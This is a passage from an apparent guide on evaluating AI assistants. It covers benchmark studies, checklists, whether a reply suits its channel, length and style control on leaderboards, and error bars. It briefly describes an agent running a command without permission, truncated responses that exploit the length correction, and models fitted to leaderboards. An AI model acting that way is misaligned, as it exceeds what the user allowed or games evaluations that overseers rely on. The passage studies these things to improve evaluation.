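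Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Two people judged which was more relevant, an ordinary answer or one that ChatGPT had been told to make incomplete. RAGAS agreed with them 78% of the time, compared with 52% for ChatGPT scoring each answer out of 10. With so few questions, the 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The test also didn't include complete answers to the wrong question.

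*ARES* (2023) reports that LLM judges trained for the task were on average 14.4 points more accurate than RAGAS on answer relevance across several datasets. RAGAS's measure is still in use, for example in *ragR* (2026), an R package. It may help find off-topic responses, but it is a poor way to decide whether a response answered a precisely worded question.

### Checklists written for each question

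When a good response can take many forms, an evaluator can write a short list of yes-or-no questions about what it must contain. Developers use similar lists as training rewards, under the name of rubrics. For the git question, the list might be:

1. Does the response recommend a particular command?
2. Does that command remove the last commit from the branch?
3. Does it leave the user's changes in the files?
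4. Does the response avoid unnecessary text?

The first item tests whether the response answers the question, the next two test whether the answer is right, and the last tests whether it is concise. Response B passes only the first. A single score out of 10 wouldn't show what was wrong with it.

Le Jeune and colleagues used a one-item version in their test on misconceptions. For each question, they gave three LLM judges a criterion and some background, then took the majority verdict on whether the response met the criterion. Longer answers need more items, which gives the evaluator more chances to forget a requirement and the judge more chances to misread the response.

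*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tests how well graders handle long answers. The benchmark has 1,618 questions in English and Chinese, taken from exams and a Reddit forum, and 7,323 comparisons between answers of similar quality. Human annotators followed a checklist-like process: they picked out the key points in a reference answer, looked for them in each response, and chose the better response or declared a tie.

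The graders could also see the reference answer. Their average accuracy over the two languages was:

| Grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 54.0% |
| A rule based on length alone | 47.7% |

The best grader's score was much closer to the length rule's than a perfect score would be. But the people disagreed with the annotators' labels a fifth of the time, so their score is a fairer comparison than a perfect one. Fan and colleagues chose pairs that were hard to tell apart, so graders would probably do better on typical responses.

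The graders seldom recognised ties. GPT-4o recognised the most, but only 9.2% of those in English and 14.6% of those in Chinese. A grader that doesn't declare a tie between two equally good answers has to prefer one, and might choose by length or formatting.

Fan and colleagues found that most of the mistakes made by o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 involved misidentifying the key points or failing to penalise irrelevant or incorrect information. A checklist could reduce the first kind by listing the key points. It would help with the second only if it included items on errors and unnecessary text, like the last item in the git list. But the graders chose between whole responses, so the study doesn't show whether judging them item by item would be more accurate.

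Some apparent misjudgements may be failures to return any verdict. When the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to 0, o1-mini's accuracy on the Chinese comparisons fell from 58.9% to 5.8%. Choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would score much higher, so many of its outputs were probably unusable. An evaluator should therefore count missing or unreadable verdicts separately from wrong ones, and have people check a sample of the remaining verdicts against the same list.

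## Measuring whether a response suits the mode of interaction

A response can give the right command with nothing unnecessary and still be the wrong kind of reply. If a user tells a coding agent to undo the last commit and the agent only replies `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, the reply passes every item on the git checklist, but the agent hasn't undone the commit.

The mode of interaction consists of the channel and the kind of reply the exchange calls for. The channel may be a chat window, a voice assistant, a terminal or an agent (a system that can run commands and edit files). The reply may be an answer, a clarifying question, an action, an acknowledgement, or joint exploration, in which the user and the assistant work out what the problem is.

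### One request in four channels

Suppose the user's request is "Undo my last commit but keep the changes." The facts are the same in every channel, but the best reply differs:

| Channel | Suitable reply | Unsuitable reply with the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | `git reset --soft HEAD~1` on its own line, ready to copy | the command in the middle of a long paragraph |
| Voice assistant | "Use git reset with the soft option to go back one commit. Shall I send the exact command to your screen?" | "git reset dash dash soft HEAD tilde one", spoken once |
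| Terminal tool that puts its reply on the command line | `git reset --soft HEAD~1` and nothing else | "Here's the command you need:", then the command |
| Coding agent | runs the command, checks the result and reports that the changes are still there | recommends the command and stops |

The introductory phrase is harmless in a chat window, but in the terminal it would stop the command from working.

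The right kind of reply depends on the user's message as well as the channel. If the user asks the coding agent "Which command undoes the last commit but keeps the changes?", they probably want to be told the command, and an agent that ran it would be altering their repository without permission. "Undo my last commit" could call for a clarifying question, because it doesn't say whether to keep the changes. "Thanks, that worked" calls for a brief acknowledgement. "My history is a mess and I don't know where to start" calls for exploring the problem with the user, and a full git tutorial would be a poor reply even if every sentence in it were true.

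The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a May 2024 description of how the company's models should behave, distinguishes interactive use from use by a program. In interactive use, the assistant should by default format its text and ask about ambiguous requests. When a program will read the output, the assistant should keep formatting to a minimum, match the requested format exactly and make its best attempt instead of asking. Later editions add guidance for spoken conversation, such as being concise and handling interruptions.

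An evaluator can learn from such a specification what the developer intended, but its defaults don't settle every case. An agent that makes its best attempt at "Undo my last commit" could guess that the user wants to discard the changes, and delete their work. A soft reset is safer because the user can still discard the changes afterwards.

### How content grading removes the mode

Content grading scores what a response says against a key, a rubric or a judge. The usual design leaves little room for mode to affect the result:

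- The test's author fixes the task in advance, so the model receives a complete question and doesn't have to work out what the user wants.
- The exchange has one turn. A clarifying question counts as a failure to answer, because nobody replies to it.
- Nobody has to use the reply. A person might misread it, or be unable to choose between the options it offers.
- The key lists only facts, so a command that the agent should have run scores the same as one that the user wanted to read.

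YapBench partly avoids the second problem, because its baseline for unclear input is a request for clarification.

Changing the input from text to audio isn't enough to test whether a response suits the mode of interaction. *IFEval-Audio* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 280 items, each of which pairs a recording with a written instruction. The models had to respond in text, for example in capital letters, as a list with Roman numerals or in JSON, a data format for programs. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model followed the instructions about lists 93% of the time. That skill is useful in an assistant that listens and then writes, but the test doesn't show whether a reply would suit a voice assistant, whose users can't hear capital letters.

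The channel can also affect the content. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems through both the ordinary chat interface and the API, the connection that programs use. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API.

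The researchers removed formatting before scoring, so a difference in appearance can't explain the gap. The two routes may have used different models, however, because companies don't generally reveal which version produces a chat response. The study also didn't examine whether either route gave more suitable kinds of reply. Even so, the gap means that testing a model through the API doesn't replace testing the chat product.

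### Medical advice that people have to use

The clearest evidence that correct content isn't enough comes from a randomised University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom up to two of ten medical scenarios each. Participants had to choose what kind of care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and list the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

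Three groups each consulted one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors had set the right level of care for each scenario, and other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The team collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

The share of cases with at least one relevant condition fell at each step:

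| Where the condition appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Response of a model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Conversation between a model and a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

About 26 points were lost before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models may have had an advantage in the first row because an answer counted as right if any condition in it was relevant. A model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than participants, who listed 1.33 on average.

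The researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. VentureBeat describes one participant with a gallstones scenario who reported severe stomach pains after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. Asking where it hurt would have been a better first reply than naming a condition.

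The later loss has more to do with how the models presented their suggestions. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. A list of possible conditions is a reasonable answer for a doctor, but these users needed help choosing between them. The study didn't test replies that gave this help, so we don't know how much of the loss such replies would have prevented.

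Participants who used a model chose the right level of care no more often than the control group did, and were less likely to identify a relevant condition. VentureBeat quotes a rate of 47.0% for the control group, which, with the odds ratio of 1.76, implies a rate of about 33.5% for people using the models. The control group was therefore about 40% more likely to identify a condition. VentureBeat misread the odds ratio when it reported that the group was "76% more likely" to do so.

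Scores on examination questions poorly predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions from MedQA that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

The results may not apply to current assistants, since the team collected its data between August and October 2024. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly.

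### Turning a benchmark into a conversation

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested how conversation affects performance on questions with undisputed answers. It used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and could say whatever they liked to the assistant, which was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The published data contain 7,336 conversations.

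When the two models worked alone and could answer freely, their accuracy differed by 25 percentage points. The difference shrank to 9 points when people used the models to answer the same questions, and to 5 points when people first attempted each question themselves. A company that chose between the models on the benchmark alone could greatly overestimate how much more the larger one would help its users.

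Chang and colleagues found that people's involvement could raise or lower accuracy. People sometimes noticed the smaller model's mistakes and chose the right option anyway. With GPT-4o, they more often lowered accuracy by leaving out information or asking a related but different question. The researchers examined more than 300 conversations that ended with the person choosing a wrong answer, even though GPT-4o had answered the full question correctly in all 50 attempts. In these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer 36% of the time, a wrong one 21% of the time and no clear answer 43% of the time.

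Only 34% of all conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user copies the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user accepts the answer. (GPT-4o classified the conversations, so this figure may contain errors.)

Even so, the assistants helped more often than they did harm. People who attempted a question first corrected a wrong answer 54% of the time after consulting the assistant, and switched from a right answer to a wrong one 10% of the time. The models gave no advantage in the Oxford study, but its control group could search the web, whereas Chang and colleagues compared the assistant with no help at all. Participants in ChatBench were also given a complete question, and didn't have to decide which details of a medical history mattered.

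Human studies are expensive, so both teams tried replacing the participants with a language model. In the Oxford study, simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did, and their success on a scenario didn't predict how real participants would do on it. Chang and colleagues trained their simulator on real conversations, which raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy on new questions from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. Even a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variation between questions. A trained simulator could help a developer find likely problems before a human study, but it couldn't replace the study.

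### Replies that people hear

Speech offers a direct test of the channel, because people can judge the same words by reading them or by listening. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had GPT-4 answer 80 requests and converted the answers to speech. Three people rated each spoken answer, and the team compared the results with ratings of the written text. The scale ran from 0 to 2:

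| Quality | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Accuracy | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Right amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Right length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

A grader that checked only relevance and accuracy would have found no difference between the channels. The lower scores for length and information mostly went to answers that were too long and gave too much information. Unlike a reader, who can skip a paragraph or return to it, a listener has to follow the words in order and at the speaker's pace.

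These ratings suggest a problem with training voice assistants on comparisons that people made by reading. The preference for structured responses in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment might well have disappeared or reversed if a voice had read out the headings and list markers.

Cho and colleagues therefore collected about 20,000 preference pairs, called SpeechPref, from people who could hear the responses but not read them. They also wrote instructions for voice assistants, based partly on advice for radio journalists, that called for simple sentences and no lists or parentheses. When an answer had many steps, the assistant was to give the first three to five and ask whether the user was ready to continue, so the instructions turned a list into a conversation as well as changing its wording.

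The instructions alone cut GPT-4's average answer from 182 words to 37. For two smaller models, OLMo and Falcon, the team combined instructions and examples with training on SpeechPref. In about three quarters of comparisons, listeners preferred the resulting responses to the original model's or rated them equal. OLMo's responses fell from 211 words to 96, but Falcon's grew from 45 to 51 and became easier to read, a change that a length penalty would have discouraged.

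Cho and colleagues removed requests for code because people were unlikely to make them by voice, so their data don't show how an assistant should speak a command like the one in the git example. Preferences may also differ between languages. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training on a Japanese translation of SpeechPref, an approach that relies on Japanese listeners making the same choices as the original listeners.

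### Preferences stated long ago

The right kind of reply can also depend on what a user said weeks earlier. A programmer who has repeatedly asked for the reasons behind git commands may want an explanation with the next command, even if they don't ask for one.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark that tests whether models apply such preferences. It has 100 invented users, each with 13 preferences. Ten of each user's preferences appear in their past conversations, and the model must infer the other three. For example, someone who chooses cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies.

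Users express each of the ten preferences in four ways, from a direct statement to hints spread over several conversations. The researchers add unrelated conversations to lengthen the history, then ask a question whose most obvious answer would probably violate the preference. They tested seven models and used Claude Sonnet 4 to score the open-ended answers from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality.

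Scores fell as preferences became less explicit and had to be inferred, and as histories grew from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000. At a fixed length of 142,000 tokens, they also fell when more of the unrelated conversation came just before the final question. Adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences improved scores, which suggests that some models could retrieve the relevant information but didn't do so without a reminder.

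Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56.3% of RealPref's multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing any history, compared with 25% for guessing. Chandak and colleagues found the same weakness in other tests. In RealPref, the cause may be that the three wrong options often shared the feature that the user disliked.

The scoring rules for the open-ended answers make assumptions about the mode of interaction. A response that never mentions the user's preference gets the lowest mark for awareness, even if it follows the preference perfectly. For a user who likes short answers, `git reset --soft HEAD~1` would score 1 for awareness, while "Since you like short answers, here's a short one" could score higher despite being less suitable. The rules for quality give 2 out of 5 to a response that only asks for more information, and reserve full marks for detailed responses with several ideas. An assistant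 trained on these scores could learn to talk about the user's preferences, avoid clarifying questions and write at length.

### A proposed test of context and intent

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which a user posted in July on a European Commission community platform, proposes a more direct test of whether an assistant recognises what a user wants. The post names GPT-5.6 Thinking, an OpenAI model, as its author. It describes a single conversation in which a user remarked that several people had asked about video work, and the assistant suggested services, packages and prices. After the user objected, the assistant suggested a more elaborate commercial production system. It recognised only after further corrections that the user wanted to experiment with video generation first and consider a business later, as they had with earlier projects.

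The proposed Longitudinal Context and Intent Benchmark would give a model a long user history and a final message with several plausible interpretations. Three of its measures are particularly relevant to mode:

- **Correction burden** is the number of times the user has to redirect the assistant before it adopts the right approach.
- **Default-frame resistance** is whether the assistant avoids a generic reply that would suit many people but not this user.
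- **Counterfactual personalisation** is whether the reply changes when the test's author alters the user's history but leaves the final message the same.

Suppose two conversations end with the same message, "A colleague says I should try git worktrees." Worktrees let someone work on several branches in separate folders. In the first conversation, the user always tries new tools in a scratch repository. In the second, the user writes guidelines for a large team. A small experiment would suit the first user, and a discussion of how worktrees would affect the team would suit the second. An assistant that gave both users the same general introduction would fail. The test should also vary a detail that doesn't matter, such as the user's home town, to catch assistants that change their replies for no good reason.

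An evaluator measuring correction burden should count abandoned conversations separately, because a user who gives up after one bad reply makes no corrections. The evaluator also shouldn't count a useful clarifying question as an error, even though it takes up a turn. Otherwise an assistant that asked a sensible question could get the same score as one that guessed wrongly once.

The post contains no experimental data. Its account of the conversation comes from the model it criticises, and it acknowledges that a capable human colleague might also have misunderstood the opening remark. The post illustrates the hypothesis that an assistant can have the relevant history and still give a generic reply, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens. RealPref is better evidence that models can fail to use a long history, though it tests preferences about things like food and hotels more than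 preferences about the kind of reply a user wants.

### Grading mode when people disagree

One might object that the right kind of reply is too subjective to grade. Some people would like the coding agent to ask before it touches the repository, and others would find the question annoying. An evaluator can allow for this by listing several acceptable replies for each item:

| Message to a coding agent | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
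|---|---|---|
| "Undo my last commit." | a soft reset with a note that the changes remain, or a question about whether to keep them | discarding the changes, or only explaining how to undo a commit |
| "Which command undoes the last commit but keeps the changes?" | naming the command | running it without permission |
| "Thanks, that worked." | a brief acknowledgement | another explanation |

If an item accepts too many kinds of reply, it no longer tests anything. If two of five kinds are acceptable, an assistant that chose a kind at random would pass 40% of the time. The evaluator should report that figure beside the results.

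Several people should label the acceptable replies independently, before they see any model's response. Cohen's kappa, like Scott's π, corrects their agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 85 of 100 items and would agree on 40 by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75. Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 between two people who scored RealPref answers, which suggests that people can apply such rules fairly consistently. But the figure is based on only 20 answers, and the raters had practised using the rules together. High agreement also doesn't show that the rules are right, since both raters could mark down every clarifying question.

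When raters disagree about an item, the evaluator can ask them why. If both kinds of reply seem reasonable, both belong on the list. If the disagreement comes from missing context, such as whether the user has shared the commit with colleagues, the evaluator should add that context to the item.

The best answer to the objection is to measure what users achieve. For the git request, the evaluator could randomly assign people to different assistants and give each person a practice repository. A script would then check whether the last commit was gone and the changes were still there. The evaluator wouldn't need to decide whether asking a question or acting immediately was better, because the results would show which led to more successes. Recording the time taken and the number of corrections would show how much effort each success took from the user.

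Such a study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%. It would also benefit from a control group without the assistant, because the Oxford study would have looked much more favourable to the models if it had compared them only with one another.

Joint exploration is harder to assess this way, because it may have no final state for a script to check. The evaluator could ask users whether the conversation helped them decide what to do next, then check a week later whether they had done it. Relying on their answers alone would be risky, because people might rate a long, well-organised reply highly even if it hadn't helped them decide anything.

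## Combining the checks into one evaluation

After running these tests, an evaluator still has to decide which of two assistants is better. It is safer to decide first which responses are acceptable, then compare length and presentation only among those. The usual method is to add the results into one score, which can let a well-presented wrong answer beat a plain correct one.

### The order of the checks

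The protocol has five steps:

1. Before reading any responses, write down the question that each item asks, the acceptable modes of reply and a minimal sufficient answer.
2. Check that what the response says is correct.
3. Check that it answers the question.
4. Check that it uses an acceptable mode.
5. Compare length and presentation among the responses that passed steps 2 to 4.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Undo my last commit but keep the changes."

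| Agent's reply | Correct? | Answers the question? | Suitable mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends `git revert HEAD`, under headings | no | yes | no |
| Says that git can undo a commit without losing changes | yes | no | no |
| Replies `git reset --soft HEAD~1` and stops | yes | yes | no |
| Runs that command and confirms the result in a sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| Runs that command and confirms the result in six paragraphs | yes | yes | yes |

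Only the last two replies reach step 5, where the shorter one is better unless the six-paragraph one contains something the user needed. If the label allows a clarifying question, a reply that asks for the missing information passes step 3.

The evaluator can do steps 2 to 4 in any order, because a response has to pass all three. They should complete all three even after a failure, since the pattern of failures shows what to fix. But the labels have to come first, because someone who has just read a fluent explanation of `git revert` may decide that the user wanted an explanation.

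The evaluator should compare length last, and only on items that both assistants passed. Suppose half the items need about 20 words and half need about 200. An assistant that passes every item would average about 110 words per passed item, while one that passes only the shorter half would average about 20 and look far more concise.

### How a weighted sum can favour a wrong answer

Suppose a rubric gives correctness a weight of 0.4, and depth, clarity and organisation 0.2 each:

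| Response | Correctness | Depth | Clarity | Organisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but polished | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Correct and short | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.58 |

The wrong response scores higher. If a response must be correct to get any points, the wrong one scores 0 and the short one still scores 0.58.

Raising the weight on correctness above 0.41, with the other three sharing the rest equally, would also reverse this result. A weight above 0.5 would put every correct response above every wrong one, but an assistant that is right less often could still have a higher average over many items. With a weight of 0.6, an assistant that is right 70% of the time and gets full marks for everything else averages 0.82, while one that is right 95% of the time and gets half marks for everything else averages 0.77. An evaluator should therefore report the share of correct responses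 separately, whatever the weights.

Weighted sums of this kind are common. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) scores research answers on 3,934 criteria, 2,048 of them for factual accuracy and the rest for breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. The Korean essay rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) gives 40 points for content, 10 for organisation and 50 for expression, so an essay could score 60 with no marks for content. That may suit a writing test, but not a test of whether an assistant answers questions.

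A criterion's stated weight may also differ from its actual influence on the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can separate good from bad responses more sharply on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge gives 0.7 to correct responses and 0.5 to wrong ones, but 0.9 to organised responses and 0.1 to disorganised ones. If correctness has a weight of 0.4 and organisation 0.2, being correct adds 0.08 to the total and being organised adds 0.16.

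Some rubrics list criteria without a rule for resolving conflicts between them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) argues that such a rubric doesn't determine a winner when its criteria conflict, and a judge that picks one has supplied its own trade-off. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, left that trade-off unstated in 29.8% of the conflicts tested. The paper proposes requiring evaluators to declare the rule they use. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) fixes the rule before the judge sees any responses by converting the rubric into a graph of criteria and conditions.

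Some evidence suggests that the method of combining scores matters little. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judgements on them fixed, and found that neither weighting the criteria nor grouping them in a hierarchy gave consistent improvements. The design of the criteria mattered more. These results don't settle whether good presentation should be able to make up for a wrong answer, but they suggest that a condition won't work well if the criterion it enforces is poorly designed.

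*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, treats a rubric as too easy if a response containing the predicted common error would meet all the mandatory criteria. For the git item, the evaluator could try the rubric on a polished response that recommends `git revert HEAD` before using it to grade any assistant.

### When an answer is partly right

A pass-or-fail condition scores an answer with one error the same as an answer with nothing right. If a user asks for five unrelated git commands and the response gets four right, it receives no credit. Pass-or-fail scoring also produces many ties, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* notes. It may therefore not distinguish between two assistants when one makes larger errors than the other.

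The evaluator can score the five commands as separate items only if they don't depend on each other. When they do, a response that gets four of the five right could leave a repository in a worse state than before. For such items, the label should list in advance the errors serious enough to fail the response. A reasonable rule is to fail a response if following it would leave the user worse off than having no response. Lesser errors can reduce a separate correctness score, which presentation can't raise.

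Requiring a response to pass every check also gives it more chances to be failed by mistake. If each of three checks wrongly fails 5% of good responses, and the mistakes are independent, about 14% of good responses will fail at least one. This may matter little when comparing two assistants if it affects both equally. But an LLM judge biased against terse answers might wrongly mark more of them incorrect, so the correctness check would reintroduce the preference for length. People should therefore recheck a sample of the failures, including some very short responses.

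### Length-controlled win rates

An evaluator can use statistical control instead of conditions. A judge or voters choose between whole responses, and the evaluator then estimates how much length affected their choices and removes that effect.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for the AlpacaEval benchmark, where an LLM judge compares each assistant's responses with a baseline model's on 805 instructions. They fitted a regression with three terms:

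P(assistant preferred) = sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term represents how good the assistant is relative to the baseline. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two responses and levels off when that difference is large. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Setting the length term to zero gives the predicted win rate for responses of equal length.

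Suppose an assistant wins 60% of comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and its extra length accounts for 0.30 of that on every instruction. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a length-controlled win rate of about 53%.

The regression can separate the two effects because the difference in length varies between instructions. If the assistant wins more often when its response is much longer than the baseline's, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

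Dubois and colleagues tested the method by telling models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. With length control, one version of GPT-4, whose responses were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places in the ranking. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's also increased from 0.94 to 0.98, but Arena's voters may favour long responses too, which weakens this support for the method.

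A developer could also exploit the length correction. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters and kept only the best ones whole, its ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but its length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the responses' short length. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate. A correctness check would have failed the truncated responses.

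### Style control on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, extended the idea to formatting in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + … + γ_4 z_4)

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and each γ measures how strongly a feature affects votes. Each z is the relative difference in one feature:

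z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

On this scale, a 20-token gap is a difference of 0.02 between responses of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between responses of 40 and 20 tokens. Ranking models by β alone gives the style-controlled leaderboard. With this control, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

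*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been Arena's default since May 2025. However, the search leaderboard went back to uncontrolled ratings in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases in votes from converted one-to-one chats: voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

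The choice of controls also affects rankings on other leaderboards. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, while controlling for Markdown moved OpenAI's o3, which often left its responses unformatted, from ninth to fifth. Scale AI also controls for loading time, because users tended to prefer the slower response. The company suggests users may have taken the wait as a sign of thoroughness, which would resemble the effort effect in psychology.

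The largest ranking shifts come from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 votes and controlled for formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure together, which moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The effect of a single feature was also hard to isolate. A standard increase in bold text raised the odds of winning by 27% when analysed alone, by 19% alongside other formatting, and by about 11% with all the features included.

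### When control removes real value

The main objection to statistical control is that presentation sometimes helps the reader. For example, two assistants might give the same fifteen commands, one in a numbered list and the other in a paragraph. Voters prefer the list because it is easier to follow. If lists win votes throughout the data, the regression attributes this preference to formatting and rates the assistants as equal, although the one that used a list is more useful.

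Length raises the same problem, because an assistant may write much more than its rival on the instructions that need more explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a worked explanation could make a response both longer and better, and that they can't separate the two effects with their data. Counterfactual rewriting gives better evidence of a feature's own effect.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared raw and adjusted rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured capability better. They recommend publishing both side by side. A large gap between an assistant's two positions shows that its rank depends on presentation, and the evaluator can then check whether that presentation helped.

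Control can also leave biases in place, because it covers only the features someone has measured. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added emoji and emotional tone to Arena's features, which moved some expressive models down the leaderboard and Claude 3.7 up. None of these regressions has a term for jargon or self-analysis.

Controlling for style doesn't check whether a response is correct. Voters who don't know git might choose `git revert HEAD` over the right command even if both responses were single lines. An evaluator should therefore apply the conditions first, then report raw and style-controlled preferences among the responses that passed.

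### Votes, items and error bars

At step 5, people should vote on at least a sample of the pairs without knowing which assistant wrote which response. Arena now also ranks models with a reward model trained on its votes, and reports that this model is 8–10% more accurate than leading LLM judges at predicting human preferences. But such a model can learn the voters' biases, so it can't show whether their preferences are justified.

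The votes also need to be checked. Huang and colleagues discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both responses, and added attention checks in which one response was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in the first round, but only 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes met the standards for inclusion. Asking voters to explain their choices may also help. In *SocialArena* (2026), where raters had detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, the longer response won only 51% of the time. However, the responses were short role-playing texts with a median length difference of three tokens, so length had little chance to influence the raters.

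Some items should need a long answer, so that the evaluation doesn't reward extreme brevity. The evaluator should also keep the items out of training data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that private testing and unequal access to Arena's data let developers fit their models to the leaderboard. Scale AI doesn't share the votes behind its rankings, or closely similar data from the previous 60 days, with outside parties.

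For a pass rate p on n independent items, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A pass rate of 60% on 300 items has a margin of about 5.5 percentage points. Halving it would take 1,200 items.

The margin for a comparison can be smaller if both assistants answer the same items. Suppose that, out of 300 items, the first assistant passes 30 that the second fails, and the second passes 18 that the first fails. The difference is 12 items, or 4 percentage points, with a margin of about 4.5 points, so it could still be due to chance. Testing each assistant on a separate set of 300 items would give a margin of nearly 8 points.

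Similar items provide less information than independent ones. If the 300 items are 100 questions in three wordings each, and results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 150 independent items, and the 5.5-point margin widens to 7.8 points. Repeated votes by the same person have a similar effect. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that they calculated their error bars as if votes were independent, so the error bars don't account for this.

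Excess length needs a different method, because a few very long responses can distort an average. Borisov and colleagues report medians and estimate their uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw 1,000 samples from the original prompts, allowing repeats within each sample, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting medians.

### Warning signs

Some patterns in the results call for a particular check:

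| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| Scores rise with length while correctness stays flat | Compare excess length on items that both versions pass, then collect blind votes on those pairs |
| An assistant's rank changes greatly under style control | Rewrite its responses to change one feature at a time, and compare the grader's choices with people's |
| The grader prefers the same response whatever the question | Run the question-reversal test |
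| Scores rise when responses include more reflection | Replace the reflection with neutral filler of the same length |
| Responses become shorter and more confident | Ask factual questions that need written answers, and check whether confidence still separates right from wrong |
| Correctness is high but users keep rephrasing their requests | Check the mode labels, then measure what users achieve |
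| Scores are much higher on published items than on new ones | Look for the published items in the training data |
| One benchmark score drops suddenly | Count the responses that the scoring program couldn't read |

Two of these signs appeared in Huang and colleagues' experiment, in which ten AI agents each trained an assistant and then trained it further using people's votes. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved most with voters. Its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below a reference assistant to 35 below, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Across the ten assistants, benchmark scores hardly changed, and their changes weren't clearly related to those in ratings. The longer answers may have been more useful, since 61 tokens is too short for many requests, or the style control may have removed only part of the effect of length. Blind votes on pairs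 of correct answers, with the longer one cut to the essentials, would help distinguish between these explanations.

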